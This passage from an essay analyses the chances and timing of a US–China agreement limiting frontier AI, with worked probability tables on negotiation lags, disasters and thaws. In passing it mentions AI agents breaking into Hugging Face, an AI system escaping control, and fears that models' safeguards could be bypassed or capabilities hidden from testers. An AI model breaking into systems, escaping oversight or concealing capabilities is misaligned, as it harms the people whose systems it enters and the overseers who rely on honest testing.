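Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose something closer to a self-enforcing deal. They think traditional arms control suits AI poorly because the same systems have civilian and military uses, so inspectors would need access to both economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that sets standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. Companies would have a commercial reason to stay, since leaving could shut them out of valuable markets. This might work while markets are worth more than anything members could win by force with AI, but decisive capabilities would change that. The cartel would also be a substantive agreement only if its standards governed how members develop AI, not just how they label it.

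### Not knowing who will win

The opposing argument is that governments should find it easier to agree before they know who will come out ahead, because an obvious winner has little reason to share. Oran Young, a political scientist who studies international institutions, argued in 1989 that a "veil of uncertainty" helps negotiators, because a government that can't tell which rules will favour it has reason to support fair ones.

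The size of this effect depends on how likely each side thinks it is to win. Suppose the winner of an AI race gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, but there is a 20% chance that racing causes a disaster that leaves both with nothing. An agreement would be slower but safer, and would give them 90 to divide. If both think the race is even, each expects 40 from racing and would prefer an equal share of the 90, which is 45.

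If both countries agree that the United States has an 80% chance of winning, the United States expects 64 from the race and China expects 16. They could still make a deal, perhaps with 70 going to the United States and 20 to China. But Chinese leaders would be much harder to persuade, and the deal would depend on the United States giving China its share later.

If the two sides disagree about their chances, a deal may be impossible. If Washington thinks it has an 80% chance and Beijing thinks its own chance is 40%, Washington wants at least 64 and Beijing at least 32, a total of 96, but there are only 90 to divide. On these figures, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 112.5%. Chris McGuire's description of 2026, in which the United States is ahead and China believes it can catch up, sounds a lot like this kind of disagreement.

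The alarm that comes with short timelines can make a deal possible even between two governments that both expect to win the race. If both thought the race had a 40% chance of ending in disaster, Washington would expect 48 from racing and Beijing 24, which would leave 18 of the 90 to spare. But both would have to be alarmed about AI in general, not only about their rival's AI.

Governments are more willing to sign an agreement while neither knows who will win the AI race, but the agreement comes under strain once one of them does know. Signing early is therefore most useful if the agreement also prevents anyone from winning, or gives each side a physical way to stop a breach by the other, such as Finke's shared keys.

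### The size of the American lead

A large American lead counts against a deal on both arguments, because it makes the commitment problem worse and removes most of the uncertainty about who will win. But a country that is two years ahead can slow down for a few months without losing the race, which it couldn't do with a lead of two weeks.

The US lead over China looks small on public evidence. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines the results of many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi. One index is weak evidence, though, and a developer can raise its test scores by distilling a competitor's model without matching the competitor's research.

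Comparing only public models may also be misleading. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration shows up clearly only when unreleased models are included. If American companies are moving at twice the old pace, a seven-month lead contains as much progress as 14 months used to. The capability gap could therefore keep growing even if the lead in months stays the same. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but nobody has published a comparable study of them.

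The risk of theft, however, could make an agreement more attractive. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. An American government that took this risk seriously would see its lead as temporary, which is a good reason to bargain while it lasts. But it might also decide to tighten security and use the lead quickly.

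Even a real lead in AI may be hard to turn into a victory. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that an American bid for dominance would require the United States to stay ahead, keep control of its own systems, avoid a war and convert better AI into a decisive advantage over everyone else. They oppose such a bid and want a coordinated halt, so they have reason to stress the difficulties, but all four requirements are real. If each had a 70% chance of being met given that the earlier ones were, the bid would have a 24% chance of success. A president who assumed that the leader simply wins would badly overestimate the value of racing.

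### Secrecy

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and told METR it did so to withhold information that could help other AI developers go faster. That is a sensible commercial reason, but such redactions leave outside governments unable to check how fast the leading companies are moving.

Young's argument is about uncertainty that both sides share. Secrecy creates a different kind, in which each side knows its own position but has to guess the other's. Each government sees its own best unreleased work but only its rival's public products, which makes overconfidence more likely. This is how the two countries in the example above end up with chances that add up to 120%. To correct its rival's estimate, a government would have to reveal something that might help the rival catch up.

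Researchers disagree about whether faster progress would reduce this uncertainty. In the same collection as Fearon, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows what anyone else has, and that a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, but the METR report suggests that companies become more secretive as their research speeds up. A slower race with more inspection therefore seems more likely to lead to an agreement than a faster one.

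Secrecy also affects the main alternative to a signed agreement, in which each country restrains its AI projects because the other threatens to sabotage them. Barnett and Scher think this could be stable only if the projects are easy to see. Security would have to be strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists but weak enough to let a rival government watch and interfere. For now, frontier training needs many thousands of chips, which makes projects visible. This mutual restraint would not be a substantive agreement, because nobody signs anything, but it could give both governments a reason to replace it with one.

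### Will the negotiation fit?

Guest's estimate of the negotiation lag, which has a median of four years, can be compared with these deadlines. His distribution is roughly lognormal with a 90% range of two to eight years, so the logarithm of the lag has a standard deviation of ln(2)/1.645 = 0.42. On that scale, three years is 0.68 standard deviations below the median (ln(3/4)/0.42 = −0.68), which gives about a 25% chance of a signature within three years.

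The second half of the table uses a median of 1.5 years and the same spread, so the 90% range runs from nine months to three years. That range is a reasonable guess for governments that had already drafted the text and tested the inspections. In both halves, the second row includes a factor of 40%, Guest's rounded chance that serious negotiations start.

| | Within 2 years | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
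|---|---|---|---|
| Median lag of 4 years: signed, if serious talks start | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| The same, times 40% | 2% | 10% | 28% |
| Median lag of 1.5 years: signed, if serious talks start | 75% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| The same, times 40% | 30% | 38% | 40% |

If transformative AI is two years away, the lag matters most by far. Shortening the median lag from four years to 1.5 raises the chance of a signature from 2% to 30%, while doubling the chance of serious talks to 80% raises it only to 4%. If transformative AI is five years away, shortening the lag raises the chance of a signature from 28% to 40%, and doubling the chance of serious talks raises it to 56%. At four years, the two changes help about equally. Someone who expects transformative AI soon therefore has more reason to fund draft treaties and trial inspections, while someone who expects it later has more reason to worry about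 whether the governments will want to talk.

With only one year available, the chance of an agreement is below 0.1% with the longer lag and about 7% with the shorter one. A government that first became alarmed at the start of 2027 could not expect to sign an agreement as demanding as Guest's before the end of that year.

These figures all start from a risk awareness moment, so they still have to be multiplied by the chance that one happens in time. Suppose AI becomes decisive at the end of 2029 and there is a 60% chance of a moment by the end of 2027, which would leave two years to sign an agreement. The chance of signing in time is then about 1% with the longer lag and 18% with the shorter one, plus whatever a later moment could add.

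The same method shows when greater alarm offsets having less time to negotiate. Suppose a moment has a 30% chance of occurring with five years left or, if progress is fast, a 60% chance of occurring with only two years left. With a four-year lag, fast progress cuts the chance of an agreement from about 8% to 1%. With a 1.5-year lag, it raises the chance from 12% to 18%. So whether short timelines make an agreement more or less likely depends largely on how well prepared the negotiators are.

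Most forecasters are unsure when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose one thinks it is equally likely to arrive two, five or ten years after a moment. With a four-year lag, the chances of an agreement in those three cases are 2%, 28% and 39%, which average 23%. Someone who forecasts 23% overall may therefore believe an agreement is almost impossible if AI moves fast, and a government planning for that case should not use the average.

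The calculation treats the lag, the deadline and the chance of serious talks as independent, though they almost certainly aren't. Leaders with two years left would probably negotiate faster, but they might also be less willing to negotiate because the prize would be so close. Guest's figures are also too pessimistic for a weaker agreement, such as a promise to report the largest training runs in advance.

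### The Bristol estimate

In 2023 the Bristol AI Safety Centre, a British group, published a follow-up to Guest's work, estimating at least a 40% chance that there was enough time to put his proposed agreement into practice before it stopped being useful. The author expected negotiations to take only one or two years but deferred to Guest's estimate of four because Guest had studied the subject more closely. Setting up working oversight might then take another 6 to 12 months.

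The follow-up relied on a review of earlier forecasts that gave a median of 2045 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2025. It defined transformative AI as software that could raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to more than 20%. It also gave a 60% chance of a risk awareness moment by 2026.

The 40% was a judgement, but a simple calculation gives a similar figure. If the moment came in 2026, four years of talks and up to a year of setting up inspections would last until 2031. A straight line between the review's estimates of 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2045 gives a 78% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2031. Multiplying that by the 60% gives 47%.

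The moment has not obviously happened yet, so I move it to 2027 and the finish to 2032. I keep the 60% unchanged, and the result then depends almost entirely on whose dates one uses. The chances in the middle column are rough readings of each forecast.

| Expected date | Chance that it comes after 2032 | Times 60% |
|---|---|---|
| General AI in the late 2050s (LEAP's median expert) | 90% | 54% |
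| Almost all AI research automated around 2032 | 50% | 30% |
| Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | 10% | 6% |

The original 40% is still defensible for someone who agrees with LEAP's experts, but it is much too high for anyone who finds the November forecasts even half convincing. Weighting the three rows equally gives 30%. If the lag were 1.5 years instead of four, the finish would move to about 2029 and all three figures would rise.

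The 40% is the chance that there is enough time for an agreement, not the chance that governments reach one. Multiplying by Guest's separate 40% for serious negotiations would bring even the original figure down to 16%.

The forecast of a risk awareness moment by 2026 looks wrong at the time of writing, though nobody can score it definitively, because such a moment need not lead to visible action. The follow-up put the chance that one was already under way in 2023 at 44% for American policy elites and somewhat over 50% for Chinese ones. Three years later, neither government is behaving as if one had occurred. A 60% forecast should fail four times in ten, so one miss is weak evidence about the author's judgement, but it suggests that alarm among elites takes longer to build than people close to the subject expect.

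### Agreements after the first decisive systems

The two governments might also reach an agreement late, after one has built a decisive system but before it has used it. By definition, that government would no longer need its rival's consent, but it could still have reasons to sign. It might not trust its own system, or it might expect a spy to steal the model within months. It might also fear that its rival would attack before the system was ready to stop it.

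The closest precedent is discouraging. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up under international control, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Under either plan, one side would have had to trust the other when it was itself most vulnerable, and the talks failed. The United States had also already used the bomb, and the Soviet Union was confident it could build its own. A government with no hope of matching a rival's AI system might accept worse terms than the Soviet Union would.

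An AI agreement would probably have to come much faster. If the holder's system could improve itself, there might be only months between building it and using it. Even with a median lag of 1.5 years, the chance of a signature within six months is below 1%. The US and China agreed on their incident channel in days, which suggests that a late deal is possible only if the text and the means of enforcing it already exist. Barnett and Scher recommend preparing both by building a technical and legal "off switch" that governments could use once they wanted a halt. It would be useful even to people who don't expect a halt, because it costs much less than stopping and keeps the option open.

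A late agreement could still count as substantive, because the definition sets no conditions on timing or fairness. If the United States used a decisive lead to make China accept inspections of its data centres, while American companies carried on as before, a forecaster would have to record that as a success. A treaty signed after an AI system had escaped would also count, even though limits on new systems might achieve very little by then. A deal that only shared out the profits would not count.

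The Metaculus treaty questions don't exclude late or one-sided agreements, so some of the forecast probability may come from such agreements. A forecaster who cares about preventing danger could instead ask about the chance of an agreement that binds both the US and China to limits before a superhuman AI researcher exists. The AI Futures Project's dates leave about a year to reach one.

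## Whether forecasters assume that disaster must come first

If a superhuman AI researcher is only about a year away, an agreement that has to wait for a disaster will probably come too late. Many people who write about AI treaties seem to think an agreement does have to wait, which is a stronger claim than most of the published forecasts support.

### After, because and only if

Someone who expects disaster to come first could mean any of these:

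- **After:** a disaster happens, and governments later sign an agreement. This only describes the order of events, so it can be true even if the disaster had no effect.
- **Because:** the disaster makes governments more likely to sign than they would have been otherwise.
- **Only if:** without a disaster, governments have almost no chance of signing.

A diplomat who believes the "because" claim should have a draft agreement ready for the day after a disaster, while one who believes the "only if" claim has little reason to negotiate before a disaster happens.

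Participants in the 2023 workshop thought a catastrophe would make limits on AI more likely, but they did not treat one as a requirement. They gave American limits on computing power a 10% chance without a catastrophe, a third of the chance they gave with one. Will Aldred, who wrote up the workshop for Metaculus, called a moderate catastrophe a possible "galvanizing event" and said the idea came up repeatedly. The organisers also wrote four scenarios for 2030, two of which include firm limits on AI. In one, minor disasters and a consensus among experts persuade society to stop. In the other, a multinational body controls the only superintelligent system and supports a global agreement against building rivals, and the outline includes no disaster.

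A survey of foreign policy experts also supports the view that a disaster would make an agreement more likely. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses collected for the Council on Foreign Relations between 30 April and 16 June 2026. More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent, meaning that more of the major countries would follow common, enforceable rules. Another 9% expected little effect, so up to a fifth thought an accident would make governance more fragmented. When asked what was most likely to lead to a binding multilateral agreement, the largest group chose a deal between the US and China.

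In the council's summary of the survey, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal make the finding sound much stronger. They write that more than 70% of respondents called an accident "the most likely trigger for change". The published results don't support this, because respondents judged the effect of each event separately. A similar share thought that a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, which is nearly true by definition. Brandt and Segal conclude from the finding about accidents and the dim prospects for a US–China deal that things will get worse before they get better. Someone who read only the summary could easily think that experts expect no progress without a disaster.

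Kitsch Liao comes closest to claiming that disaster must come first. He told VOA that lethal AI mistakes would recur until a catastrophe forced a change. But in the same interview he wanted people to work out how AI errors could start or escalate a war "before paying a terrible price", so he seems to have been predicting what governments will do while hoping they do better. Guest explicitly named a precondition, but it was alarm rather than disaster. He thought it about 90% likely that his agreement would need a risk awareness moment among policy elites, which a book or a very capable system could cause as well as a disaster.

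Some of the numbers can test "only if" directly. If an agreement is impossible without a disaster, it cannot be more likely than the disaster. In August 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 17% chance that the US and China would be party to a treaty by 2030. LEAP's experts gave about a 16% chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2031. Even if every such event led to a treaty, about one point would have to come from worlds without one, which is too small a gap to prove anything. The gap is wider on the separate Metaculus question that requires only signatures. Its forecast for 2030 was 26% that month, so at least 10 points would have to come from worlds without a disaster. (The two groups might simply disagree about how dangerous AI is.)

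LEAP's own forecasts allow a fairer test, because the same panel gave a 50% chance that a Western government would restrict an AI system's initial release by 2030. Since the chance of a disaster was only about 16%, at least 34 of those 50 points, or 68%, must come from cases where no disaster happens. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panellists who expected an early restriction argued that Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model showed that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They did not think governments needed a disaster before restricting their own companies. A treaty is harder to reach, but at least some of the same alarm would push governments towards one.

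### How much of the probability depends on a disaster

Suppose there is a 16% chance of an agreement by about 2030. This was the workshop's figure for a treaty, and it is close to the Metaculus forecast that both countries would be party to one. Suppose also that a disaster triples the chance. The workshop gave that ratio for American limits on computing power, so using it for a treaty is only illustrative.

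Call the chance of an agreement without a disaster *p*, so the chance with one is 3*p*. The workshop put a disaster at 80%, which gives:

0.80 × 3*p* + 0.20 × *p* = 2.6*p* = 16%

So *p* is 6.2%, and the chance of an agreement after a disaster is 18.5%. Worlds with a disaster contribute 0.80 × 18.5% = 14.8 of the 16 points, or 92%. But if the disaster had no effect, those worlds would still contribute 0.80 × 6.2% = 4.9 points. Only the other 9.8 points (calculated before rounding), or 62% of the total, are due to the disaster.

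LEAP's stricter event has a probability of 16%, so the equation becomes 0.16 × 3*p* + 0.84 × *p* = 1.32*p* = 16%. The chance of an agreement is then 12.1% without a disaster and 36.4% with one. Cases with a disaster contribute 5.8 of the 16 percentage points, or 36% of the total. Some of those agreements would have happened anyway, so the disaster itself accounts for only 24% of the total.

The table repeats the calculation for a disaster that has no effect and for one that makes an agreement ten times as likely.

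| Effect on the chance of an agreement | Workshop's disaster (80%): share in worlds with one | Share due to it | LEAP's disaster (16%): share in worlds with one | Share due to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Triples it | 92% | 62% | 36% | 24% |
| Ten times as likely | 98% | 88% | 66% | 59% |

The top row shows why predicting an agreement "after" a disaster is a weak claim. When a disaster is 80% likely, 80% of agreements will come in worlds with a disaster even if disasters have no effect on the chance of an agreement. The workshop's forecasts also did not specify the order, so those agreements will include some that come before the disaster.

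These shares depend on how likely the disaster is and how many times more likely it makes an agreement. They don't depend on the overall chance of an agreement, so two people who put it at 9% and 26% can still get the same table. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how much of a disease is due to smoking. The definition of a disaster affects both its likelihood and its effect. If a cabinet minister's statement of concern is enough, the disaster is likely but should have little effect. Requiring 50 deaths makes it less likely but should make its effect larger. For LEAP's disaster to account for half of the probability of an agreement, it would have to make an agreement more than seven times as likely.

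The shares in the "due to it" columns are also correct only if the disaster itself causes the whole increase. If very capable AI makes both disasters and agreements more likely, part of the tripling would have happened without the disaster, and the true shares are lower.

### Routes without a disaster

Governments can become alarmed by what an AI system can do before it has hurt anyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted it three days later. Officials feared that people could bypass the model's safeguards and use it to find weaknesses in software. The OECD's *US Government Orders Shutdown of Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists no actual harm.

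Chinese analysts were also worried before the summer. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a May essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks. The essay used Mythos as an example of why AI risk had become a global issue, and argued that only China and the US could lead the response. In February, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying had called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Such alarm could lead to an agreement if it reached the leaders of both countries, but in June it led the US to cut off foreigners, which doesn't restrain American developers.

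Better relations have also produced arms limits without a disaster, as in 1972 and 1987. Bessent said the AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", a goal that two governments on speaking terms can share even if nothing has gone wrong. But although the thaw has given Trump more chances to agree to limits, The Straits Times reports that he said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

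The US could also offer China something it wants more than it wants to avoid limits on AI. Suppose a limit on training runs would leave the US 12 better off and China 10 worse off, while looser chip controls would leave China 15 better off and the US 8 worse off. Neither government would make its concession without the other's, but both measures together would leave the US 4 better off and China 5 better off, even if neither government became more afraid of AI.

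*US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a deal of roughly this kind, in which the two countries would govern computing power on equal terms instead of the US imposing controls by itself. Chips are a difficult concession for the US to make because they are closely related to the limit. The more of them China has, the more the US needs inspections and the more harm it would suffer if they failed. Tariff cuts would avoid this problem, but the two governments have discussed them on only about $30 billion of imports each way. Even a cut of 20 percentage points would save $6 billion a year, very little to offer for limits on a technology that both sides consider vital.

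In practice, Washington has kept the subjects separate. Bessent told CNBC that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. This separation protects the understanding from disputes over chips, but it also means nobody is offering chips in return for limits.

Political pressure is the remaining route to an agreement without a disaster. Shortly before the September summit, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on developing, testing and using the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) adds that all 17 were Democrats and that they asked him to consider a mutual pause. They are only about a quarter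 of the 67 senators needed to approve a treaty if every senator voted. Bernie Sanders called for a "comprehensive" treaty and compared it to the one that Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated to prevent a nuclear war (Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026)). His comparison is a fair objection to the claim that countries will reach an agreement "only if" a disaster comes first, because Reagan and Gorbachev reached theirs without a nuclear war.

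Public pressure might not achieve much by itself. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, the Bristol follow-up to Guest's work, cites an influential American study in which the preferences of average citizens had a "near-zero" effect on policy. In Brandt and Segal's survey of experts, 44% thought protests against AI would make governance more coherent and 35% expected minimal effect.

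Companies probably have more influence, since a president who dismisses activists may listen to the people building the technology. Anthropic called in June for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. But companies may be more willing to accept checks than limits. The workshop gave even odds that three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit to constraining the development or deployment of their systems before 2027. The September accord with the White House falls well short of that. It focuses on voluntary measures such as internal and external audits, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. The same report predicts that Democrats will seek stronger rules when they take control of Congress in 2027. They could try to pass reporting requirements for American companies, but they can't make Trump negotiate with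 Xi.

### What the order of events in 2026 can show

Two agreements between Trump and Xi provide a small natural test of whether governments wait for incidents before they act. They agreed to an AI dialogue in mid-May, about two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and to the incident channel in late September, about two months after the break-in.

The May agreement shows that the US and China don't need a disaster to start talking. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That has little to do with missile targeting, so the talks don't look like a response to the February missile strike on the school in Minab, even if that strike counts as an AI disaster. Alarm about models like Mythos, or two leaders looking for things to agree on, would explain the aim much better. The Geneva talks of 2024 also took place without a disaster.

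This evidence doesn't show whether governments need a disaster before they accept limits, because they haven't accepted any. They could start dialogues without a disaster but still need one before they make substantive agreements.

The September channel is harder to interpret because the incidents and better relations might explain it equally well. It came after the incidents and dealt with incidents, and by mid-September concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the summit's agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But in May, before the break-in, Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong had both recommended ways for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. The leaders also agreed to the channel during a summit that covered trade and military matters (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

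The timing is only weak evidence that the incidents mattered, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the channel had an 80% chance of appearing by the end of September if the incidents mattered, and a 60% chance if they didn't. Someone who began with even odds that they mattered should raise that probability only to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.60) = 57%. Learning much more would require knowing what officials wrote to one another in June and August, or seeing what happens in a year with a thaw and no incidents.

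### Incidents and thaws together

A serious AI incident and a US–China thaw may each do more to bring about an agreement if the other also happens. The tree below covers the period to 2035, and all its numbers are invented. It assumes a 40% chance of a thaw and a 30% chance of an incident, and that neither changes the chance of the other.

| Relations | Incident? | Chance of this branch | Chance of an agreement in it | Contribution |
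|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | No | 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% | 10% | 4.2 points |
| Hostile | Yes | 0.60 × 0.30 = 18% | 15% | 2.7 points |
| Thaw | No | 0.40 × 0.70 = 28% | 35% | 9.8 points |
| Thaw | Yes | 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% | 65% | 7.8 points |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **24.5 points** |

The total is close to Metaculus' 25% forecast for 2035. An incident adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an agreement when relations are hostile and 30 points during a thaw. Even an incident half as effective would add 15 points during a thaw, three times what the original incident adds when relations are hostile.

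There are good reasons to expect this pattern. When relations are hostile, each government is more likely to blame the other for a damaging cyberattack and less likely to believe a denial. During a thaw, officials who know one another can share evidence about what went wrong, and they may already have a text to work on. In Brandt and Segal's survey, 53% of respondents thought a conflict between the US and China would fragment AI governance.

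The Cuban missile crisis is a counterexample, because it led to a hotline and a test ban when relations were very bad. The crisis itself improved relations, and the tree leaves out this effect. If one in four incidents under hostility starts a thaw, the chance of an agreement after such an incident becomes 0.25 × 65% + 0.75 × 15% = 27.5%, so the incident adds 17.5 points instead of 5.

Incidents can also end a thaw, as the shooting down of an American spy plane did in 1960. If two in five incidents during a thaw ended it, the chance of an agreement after such an incident would fall to 0.60 × 65% + 0.40 × 15% = 45%, and the incident would add only 10 percentage points. With both changes, an incident raises the chance of an agreement more under hostility than during a thaw. The original result therefore depends on incidents leaving relations roughly as they were. A forecaster should first estimate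 how an incident would affect US–China relations, and then the chance of a treaty.

In the original tree, 43% of the probability of an agreement is in worlds where an incident occurs, and 18% is due to the incident itself. The largest contribution comes from a thaw without an incident.

### Waiting for the disaster

If officials believe that only a disaster can bring about an agreement, they have good reason to put off working on an agreement until a disaster happens. As a result, no agreement is reached without a disaster, and their belief appears to have been correct.

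Officials who wait for a disaster before acting could wait a long time. LEAP's forecasts imply about an 84% chance that no AI-caused event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion will have happened by 2031. Officials can also keep raising the threshold for action. Anyone waiting for AI agents to break into a company's systems could have acted when that happened in July 2026, but it is easy to decide afterwards that the break-in was too small. A disaster large enough to convince everyone might also come after AI has reached decisive capabilities, when a treaty would no longer help.

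People can prepare for a crisis and still act before one. A draft treaty and a team of trained inspectors are useful whatever makes leaders willing to sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists steps that governments and others could take immediately, and sets out stages that lead gradually from the present situation to the full agreement. Governments could start reporting large training runs to each other now and leave the strict rules on chips for later.

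Suppose preparation adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an agreement during a thaw, with or without an incident. In the tree, that raises the overall chance by 0.40 × 10 = 4 points, of which 2.8 come from the branch with no incident. So most of the expected benefit comes from cases without a disaster, even for someone who prepared only because she expected one.

The reply is less convincing about political effort. Advocates who push for a comprehensive treaty this year may have less credibility when a disaster makes leaders willing to listen. A strict draft written for frightened governments could also put off governments that would have accepted a milder one.

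*If-then commitments* might avoid some of this. Governments would sign in advance, and the limits would take effect only if tests showed that a model had a specified dangerous capability. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* supports this approach and calls for a global network of AI safety institutes, including China's, to decide whether a model is safe. Leaders would give up very little when they signed, and the limits could take effect before anyone was hurt. But the American and Chinese governments would have to agree on the tests beforehand, and each would worry that the other's companies had learned to hide what their models could do.
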